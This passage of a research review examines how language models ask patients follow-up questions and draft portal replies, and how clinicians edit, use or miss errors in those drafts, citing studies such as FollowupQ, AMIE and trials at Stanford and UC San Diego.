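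The FollowupQ system sends the same model separate instructions. Some tell it to find the parts of the patient's medical history and medicines list that are relevant to the message and ask about them. Others tell it to list the best and worst diagnoses that could explain the symptoms and write questions to rule out each one. The rest tell it to ask about anything unclear in the message, such as when a symptom began, what the patient has taken for it, or what "off" means. The system then pools the questions and can remove duplicates or select the most important.

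The main score is the share of the clinician's questions that the model's list also covers. In the chemotherapy example, the clinician had four questions: what "off" meant, and whether the man had a fever, headaches or diarrhoea. A model that asked about fever, diarrhoea and ten other things would score 50%. The ten extra questions would not lower its score, because the researchers reasoned that additional information can help a clinician who forgot to ask for it.

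| Llama3-8B on the 150 real messages | Questions per message | Clinician's questions covered | Messages with every question covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked as many as it thought necessary | 11 | 35% | – |
| Told to ask 40 | 30 | 40% | 15% |
| FollowupQ | 36 | 62% | 34% |
| FollowupQ, duplicates removed | 22 | 57% | – |
| FollowupQ, cut to the top ten | 10 | 42% | – |

The model could write questions when told to, but they were often not the ones the clinician asked. Increasing the number of questions from 11 to 30 raised coverage by only five points. Most of FollowupQ's gain came from questions meant to rule out the worst diagnoses, which suggests that clinicians often ask to exclude something dangerous. About 10% of the gain came from questions based on the patient's record.

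Gatto and colleagues interpret the 34% as the share of these messages for which the clinician would no longer need to ask for more information. That assumes patients would answer all 36 questions, but no patients took part. The figure also applies only to messages that had led a clinician to ask about symptoms. In Seegmiller and colleagues' data, which come from the same research group, only 5% of real replies contained such a question. At that rate, the 34% would amount to less than 2% of all messages, although clinicians may ask many more questions by phone. The reference list is one clinician's choice, which is probably one reason coverage fell so far when the system had to choose ten questions.

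The models in this test were small enough to run on a secure hospital computer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) later improved on the method in *Linking Knowledge to Care* by giving the model a structured database of medical knowledge to draw on. They report results 5% to 8% better than earlier methods.

### What people leave out when they ask a chatbot

Someone who writes to a public chatbot has to decide which facts to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In late 2024 they recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache on a night out at the cinema. The description also covers his degree course and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

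Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

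| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, whichever model they used. The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

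On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time alone and 69% of the time in conversation, and participants included one in at most 34.5% of their final answers. As a rough estimate, 26 points of this 60-point loss occurred because the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation, and the other 34 because participants didn't use a correct suggestion on the screen.

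Facts that participants left out can explain only part of those 26 points, because the models also misread messages or responded to them inconsistently. For example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Still, people often left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The researchers didn't separate answers to the model's questions from details that people volunteered, so the figures don't show how much the questions helped. One participant held back a fact on purpose to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right.

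The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them. Better questions from the models might also have helped participants choose correctly by ruling out some of the wrong conditions, though the study did not test this.

All three models date from 2024, and a current chatbot may question people more thoroughly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. Their results suggest that a replication would need real people. Language models playing the participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and these simulated users' scores showed no relationship to real participants' scores on the same scenarios.

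*MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 models with eight human experts in simulated psychiatric interviews. The experts scored 4.25 for interviewing professionalism, which reflects how efficiently they gathered information, and the best model scored 3.72. The best models scored higher on expressed empathy, with 2.16 to the experts' 1.22. Similarly, models' clearest advantage in written replies is often in tone. The same caution applies here, because real patients may be harder to interview than simulated ones.

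### Chatbots that take a history

Clinicians taking a history ask about the current problem, past illnesses, medicines and family. Developers have built chatbots to do the same before an appointment. An early system, *Talk2Care* (2023), used a voice assistant to question patients and pass their answers to clinicians. If a patient mentioned pain after surgery, it asked how bad the pain was, where it was and what affected it. Its developers instructed it not to give medical advice.

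Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) also suggests diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to decide what to ask next. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it tells the patient what it has understood and invites corrections.

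Of 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat and 98 then saw a clinician. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether the appointments went better than they would have without it, or after a nurse's phone call or a paper questionnaire.

AMIE interviewed patients well. Physicians who read the transcripts judged the past medical history inadequate in two of the 98 conversations, the medication history in one and the family history in four. Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the record. AMIE had included that diagnosis among its suggestions in 88 cases and ranked it first in 55.

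The chats also showed that two patients wanted help with something other than the reason on their chart. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The study excluded both topics, so the researchers removed these patients.

Asking more questions did not always improve AMIE's answer. When a conversation ended with the right diagnosis, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was usually good early on and got better as the conversation continued. The list didn't improve in conversations that ended with the wrong diagnosis. AMIE became more confident in both cases, so clinicians can't treat its confidence after a long interview as a sign that it is right.

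AMIE could not read the patient record or examine anyone, while the clinicians had the record, the examination and, in many cases, AMIE's transcript. Physicians compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's limited information contributed to this difference. A good interview seems to supply much of what is needed to list possible diagnoses, but less of what is needed to plan a particular patient's care.

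The clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 44 cases they had been able to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. They found it helpful in 75% of those cases and thought it might have changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, some said they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more checking them.

Physicians watched every AMIE chat live and spoke to the patients afterwards. None had to stop a conversation. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, in the version published in The Lancet in October 2026, supervisors added clinical information in five conversations, and AMIE made something up in another. A doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because a possible cancer diagnosis had made the patient anxious. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, pointed out that the study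 can't show how safe AMIE would be without close supervision. The clinic had also screened out emergencies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the research.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), the comparison group also used a chatbot. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. Two versions of the chatbot guided people through structured preparation for a medical visit, while the comparison version had minimal instructions. Independent clinicians rated the structured conversations more comprehensive, better suited to each person's health, and about equally safe. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. They were surveyed right after the chat, so the results don't show whether their clinicians learned anything new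 at the visit.

### What asking costs

A patient can answer a question at once in a live chat, but an exchange through a portal can take days. Suppose the man on chemotherapy writes on Monday evening. A nurse asks about fever on Tuesday, he answers that night, and her advice arrives on Wednesday. With the general reply, he would have known on Tuesday to call if he had a fever. It is probably safest to ask about fever and, in the same message, tell him to phone immediately if he has one. Because of this delay, clinicians who write to patients also tend to ask several questions at once, as Gatto and colleagues note, while in conversation they would usually ask them one at a time.

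Asking before the patient sends the message avoids the delay. FollowupQ is meant to show patients its questions at that point so they can add the answers to the message. But this gives the patient more work. The real messages in Gatto and colleagues' test averaged about five sentences, and FollowupQ produced 36 questions for each. Someone who feels ill might answer carelessly or give up and send nothing. Cutting the list to ten questions makes it manageable but loses about a third of the coverage.

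Some chatbots already in use set a much lower limit on the number of questions. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests three of them, one of which asks one to three clarifying questions before giving its verdict. In the test scenarios, if someone's vague chest pain is still unexplained after those questions, the correct response is to refer the person for care, so the chatbot can stop asking without having to explain the pain.

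Some patients are also reluctant to message their clinicians at all. In *Where is this coming from?* (2026), a study of how people look for information around pregnancy and birth, clinicians said they had too little time for portal messages. Patients wondered how much they should use the portal, given the burden on clinicians and the fees some health systems charge for messages. A patient who receives a follow-up question has to send another message to answer it.

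The easiest questions to avoid are those whose answers are already in the patient's record. AMIE had no access to the record, so patients had to type out their medical histories and medicines. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. The clinic probably already had most of those lists.

Asking patients about their medicines is sometimes useful because lists go out of date. But a model with access to the record can show the patient the medicines listed and ask for corrections: "Your list includes oxycodone. Are you still taking it?" The patient can answer in one word. FollowupQ could be adapted to do this because it already extracts the relevant medicines before writing its questions.

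Patients' answers are also of little use if the clinician doesn't read them before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys from the AMIE study, the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand, and presumably had to ask some of the same questions again. Some clinicians who did read the material found it inefficient to receive the transcript outside their usual preparation time, because they had to review the same patient more than once.

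Patients who distrust a chatbot may also leave out sensitive facts, even when it asks for them directly. Fewer than half of those who used AMIE felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

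## What clinicians change before a draft is sent

A draft reply can safely omit a patient's blood count if the clinician adds it before sending. This suggests a division of labour in which the model writes the general explanation, which clinicians tend to keep short, and the clinician adds the facts and decisions specific to the patient. Danielle Bitterman, a radiation oncologist who has studied such drafts, said in a Mass General Brigham release that generative AI could offer the "best of both worlds", with less work for the clinician and better education for the patient.

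### From draft to reply

Suppose the nurse opens the tired man's message and finds a draft that gives only general advice. To turn it into the reply she would have written herself, she has to find the hormone injections and the low blood count in his record, decide to order another test, write two sentences about these, and cut whatever he doesn't need. The draft saves her from typing the general advice, but searching the record and deciding on the test take as long as before. She can also skip both steps, because the draft already reads like a finished reply.

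*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) prints some of GPT-4's drafts beside the replies that physicians at UC San Diego sent in 2023. One patient's knee pain had improved, but an elbow hurt. The draft included a sentence welcoming the news about the knee, a suggestion that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, and a note that no test results were available. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and replaced nearly everything else. The physician wrote that X-rays were unlikely to show much unless the patient had fallen or hit the elbow, and expressed a preference for examining it first. The edits cut the message from 103 words to 59.

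Another patient, about to travel to Thailand, asked about a higher dose of a weight-loss medicine. The draft included an offer to prescribe it and a recommendation to book an appointment to discuss the change. The physician deleted the offer, explained that the pharmacy had said the dose could not be split, and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects. The draft also included a promise, "I will review your records", to see whether any blood tests were due. The physician reviewed them before replying and wrote that no tests seemed necessary before the appointment. The physician kept the remarks about the holiday weekend and the trip.

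In both cases the physician kept the model's courtesies and added the decisions. This is close to the proposed division of labour, except that the physicians kept little of the medical explanation. Tai-Seale and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often physicians edit drafts this thoroughly.

### How much of the draft survives

An oncology experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024 compared physicians' own replies with GPT-4 replies they had edited. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios about patients with cancer, each with a question from the patient. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions themselves, then edited GPT-4's answers to the same questions without being told who or what had written them. In 31% of cases, they thought a person had written the answer.

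The oncologists' own replies were the shortest. According to Mass General Brigham, the edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the oncologists' own replies. The oncologists often kept the drafts' educational passages, presumably because they found them useful.

The oncologists may still have included all the instructions they would otherwise have given, even though GPT-4's drafts gave less direct instruction. If an oncologist kept a long draft and added two sentences of firm advice, the result would still look mostly like the draft. To settle the question, someone would have to check whether each point in an oncologist's own reply reappeared in the edited one.

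The oncologists considered 58.3% of the drafts acceptable to send unedited and 82.1% safe. They thought 7.1% could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could put the patient at risk of death. These must be percentages of the oncologists' assessments, with some drafts assessed more than once, because 0.6% of 100 drafts is less than one. The drafts were usually risky because they didn't urgently tell the patient to get medical care. The release doesn't report how many of these omissions the oncologists corrected in editing.

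Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, counted the changes that doctors made. Nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited GPT-4o's draft directly, and a third told GPT-4o what to change. Other surgeons then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

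| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft changed by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the surgeon changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Surgeons who could edit directly left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged. In the other 34, they made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but only 14 additions. The time saved came from the drafts they didn't edit, because an answer that needed editing took about as long as one written from scratch.

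Raters still found both kinds of draft-based answer more accurate, more complete and safer than those surgeons wrote unaided. For example, one surgeon working unaided was asked whether a patient could take blood pressure medicine on the day of the operation, and wrote only that the patient should follow the doctor's instructions. Similarly, in an experiment with 13 retina specialists described by Hu and colleagues, answers that combined a specialist's work with GPT-4's scored higher for quality than answers from either alone.

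Both experiments used general questions, with no patient record to check, but the Indian surgeons often added local knowledge. They replaced the name of one surgical technique with the one more common in India, changed dollars to rupees, and told patients to avoid sunlight and dust. They also left in some advice that differed from their own. One draft allowed patients to wash their hair after a week, and a surgeon who normally tells them to wait two weeks kept it, explaining, "I didn't edit this as it's not completely wrong."

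The hospital might welcome all patients getting the same advice. Another surgeon pointed out that hospitals want doctors to agree on matters such as when patients should come back after surgery. But uniform advice is worse if the surgeon had a reason to advise two weeks for a particular patient. One of the nine said he would answer a question about swimming differently for a villager who swims in wells than for someone in a city who uses a pool. A surgeon who changes only what is plainly wrong in a draft would not make that adjustment.

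### Errors that physicians let through

In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 drafts. The researchers had made sure that four contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, one did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

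At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one caught them all. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four therefore edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit is poor evidence that a physician has checked the medical content.

The blood clot and ketoacidosis errors are at least partly omissions, because the patient needed to hear that the symptoms were an emergency. The misspelling and the vaccine advice are false statements. Physicians don't seem to have caught the false statements more often than the omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Because at least 65% of physicians missed each error, an average that low means the four miss rates must have been close together.

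Judging by these descriptions, none of the four drafts went wrong by leaving out a fact from the patient's record. The physicians could have recognised the emergencies from the symptoms. An overlooked blood count would probably be harder to catch, because they would first have to look it up, but the experiment didn't test that.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less watchful because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. If so, a better model could make review less effective, since clinicians would see errors too rarely to expect them. However, the study had no comparison group writing without drafts, so it is unknown how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

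### Which drafts clinicians use

In working clinics, clinicians discard many drafts outright. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. Epic's tool worked much as it did in Groningen, except that GPT-4 also received the last clinic note. Clinicians used an average of 20% of their available drafts. Together they used only about 14% of all drafts, so those who answered the most messages seem to have used a smaller share.

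Primary care pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, gastroenterology nurses 29%, and primary care physicians and advanced practice providers 15%. Pharmacists' messages may be more routine, though the study didn't compare message content across jobs.

Other American health systems have reported similar rates of draft use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of their drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Changes to the model's instructions raised the rate from 12% to 20%. Hu and colleagues list a pilot in which clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts, and another in which the rate rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined.

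These studies generally count a draft as "used" if the clinician started from it, even if little of it reached the patient. In the pilot that nurses later joined, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. At Groningen, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of replies, but Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that only 43% of those replies, or a quarter of all replies, kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording. That threshold is crude, and the true share may be higher, because the replies classed as keeping less than a tenth still had a median overlap of 58% on the other word-matching score.

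Clinicians who answer real patients therefore seem to change drafts far more than the Indian surgeons did. Missing patient-specific detail could explain this, but so could other faults. The Stanford clinicians' negative written comments were most often about tone (14), followed by relevance and the effect on workflow (nine each), length (eight), and incompleteness (four). Either the drafts included most of what was needed, or clinicians noticed an irritating tone more readily than a missing fact.

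Some drafts included the right detail. One Stanford clinician praised a draft because it included the last three urine test results for a patient who had mentioned frequent urinary infections while taking a certain medicine. In the pilot with 21,323 drafts, giving the model the clinician's most recent assessment and plan made some drafts useful.

When a clinician discards a draft, its omissions can't affect the reply, except perhaps by influencing what the clinician writes after reading it. At a usage rate of 20%, clinicians still write four replies in five themselves. The risk of sending replies that lack important details would grow if drafts improved enough for clinicians to use most of them, unless the improved drafts included those details.

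### Measured time and perceived effort

Drafts seem to make the inbox feel less tiring without making the work much faster. At Stanford, clinicians' average time per reply rose by 12 seconds during the pilot, a change that could easily be due to chance. But their mental workload scores fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their work exhaustion scores fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. Of the 13 comments about time, 12 were positive.

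Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may take less mental effort than writing, even when it takes as long. That may be right, but the workload result is weaker than it looks. Clinicians used an average of 8.6 drafts each in five weeks, which seems too few to relieve much exhaustion. Fewer than half completed both surveys, and the study had no comparison group. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that scores may have improved because the tool was new or because clinicians knew they were being studied.

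The San Diego study has the best design of the studies done in live clinical use. Hu and colleagues class it as the only randomised trial among the 23 studies in their review. Of 122 primary care physicians, 52 volunteered, and the researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. The other 70 worked without drafts. The analysis covered 10,679 replies, including those for which the physician ignored the draft, so it measures the effect of showing physicians drafts.

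Physicians' reading time rose by 21.8% (95% interval 5.2% to 41.0%), or about six seconds on a typical message. Their writing time fell by 5.9%, but the interval ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise. Replies became 17.9% longer with about the same writing time, which helps patients if the extra text is useful.

The New York study is more favourable. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* covers more than 55,000 messages and reports a 7% improvement in response times. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message and notes that reviewing drafts may offset it. The tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so clinicians could spend time reading drafts they didn't need. The study was also observational, so if clinicians mostly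 chose drafts for easy messages, some of the saving would have occurred without the drafts.

| Setting | Drafts used | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 20% | No clear change |
| UC San Diego, 2023 | Not reported | Longer reading, no clear change in writing |
| New York, 2023–24 | 19% | About 20 seconds less per message |
| Groningen, 2024 | 58% | No clear change |

Clinicians sometimes distinguish effort from time. In another primary care pilot that Hu and colleagues review, 72% of those surveyed thought drafts could reduce mental load and 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox. Perceived or predicted editing is an even weaker guide to time saved. Clinicians in Cao and colleagues' study expected to edit Mayo's own drafts less than Epic's, and Seegmiller and colleagues estimated editing from the text alone, but neither group measured how long clinicians took.

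All four live studies used models from 2023 or 2024, and current models with fuller access to the record may produce drafts that clinicians use more often and edit less. Clinicians wouldn't necessarily review better drafts more carefully. The time logs can't show whether clinicians checked the record at all. As in Groningen, the logs at Stanford and San Diego could miss an earlier search through the patient's notes, and they also counted time the clinician spent answering the phone. San Diego's patients were told that their physician had "reviewed and edited" the message, but that could mean anything from searching the record to reading the draft quickly.

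### Software that looks for errors

If busy clinicians overlook errors, another program could check the draft before they see it. Chen and colleagues at Stanford, a different group from the one that ran the oncology experiment, began by listing possible errors. Physicians and researchers drew up 37 types. A language model then proposed 13 more, based on 1,000 patient messages, their drafts and the clinicians' replies. A physician revised the list to 59 types in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication, accessibility, bias and stigma, and privacy.

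The checking program first determines whether a draft contains an error, then picks the error type from the list. When given clinicians' past replies to similar messages, it found more of the errors that a physician had labelled in 100 drafts and gave fewer false warnings than without them.

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the physician's errors it found | 29% | 58% |
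| Share of its warnings that matched the physician's | 23% | 44% |
| The two combined (F1) | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Past replies probably help because the program can compare the draft with what clinicians usually include. But the better version still missed four in ten errors, and more than half of its warnings didn't match the physician's. A clinician who kept getting false warnings might start to ignore them. The program also flagged wording more often than the physician did, marking communication problems in 32 drafts compared with the physician's 16.

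The researchers then ran the better version on 1,570 drafts to compare the ones clinicians had used with the ones they had discarded. The 132 used drafts averaged 0.27 errors, and the discarded drafts averaged 0.69. Clinicians were evidently good at rejecting drafts that did not answer the question, addressed the patient by the wrong name or contained another patient's data.

A few subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used than in those they didn't. Most were omissions, such as not sending the patient for more urgent care, not saying what to do if things got worse, or not considering other diagnoses. Chen and colleagues interpret this as confirming their expectation that clinicians reject obvious faults and let subtle ones through.

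The used drafts contained only 36 errors, too few to confirm this. The largest rise, for failing to recommend more urgent care, was 1.1 percentage points, which is fewer than two errors whether it is a share of the errors or of the drafts. The program that labeled the errors is also often wrong, and it checked the drafts rather than the replies patients received, so clinicians may have corrected faulty drafts before sending them.

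### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

Omissions in a draft are harder to notice than false statements. If a draft says that a tired patient's last blood count was normal, the nurse may remember that it wasn't, or open the result to make sure. Nothing on the screen prompts her to look if the draft doesn't mention a blood count. To notice the omission, she has to work out what the reply should contain and compare that with the draft. This is most of the thinking involved in writing a reply, and she may be tempted to skip it when she already has a draft.

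One of the Indian surgeons said that when writing from scratch, "I always thought 'Am I forgetting something?'" Another said that when editing, the effort went into reading eight lines of text and deciding what to add, where to add it and what to delete. A long draft probably makes omissions even harder to notice, because it looks thorough and leaves the clinician less time to think about what is missing.

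The experiments support this explanation only in part. The surgeons added much less than they deleted, but the questions they answered did not come from real patients. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians missed false statements about as often as they missed emergencies, which suggests that they were reading too quickly to catch either. No study in this report removed a known fact, such as a low blood count, from a set of drafts and counted how often clinicians put it back.

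Clinics do not yet have good reason to rely on review to restore missing details. The San Diego physicians show that review can restore them when the clinician knows the patient or looks at the record. But the simulation shows that most physicians can miss a problem far more urgent than mild anaemia, even when the clues are in the message.

It might help if drafts showed where information is missing. The San Diego draft contained a promise to review the patient's records, so the physician had to either review them or delete the promise. A draft for the tired man could contain a blank for his latest blood count, which the nurse would have to fill in or remove before sending. This would work only for facts someone had thought to ask for in advance. The need for a blood count is easy to anticipate after radiotherapy, but nobody would think to include a blank for the sore knee that keeps him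 from walking.
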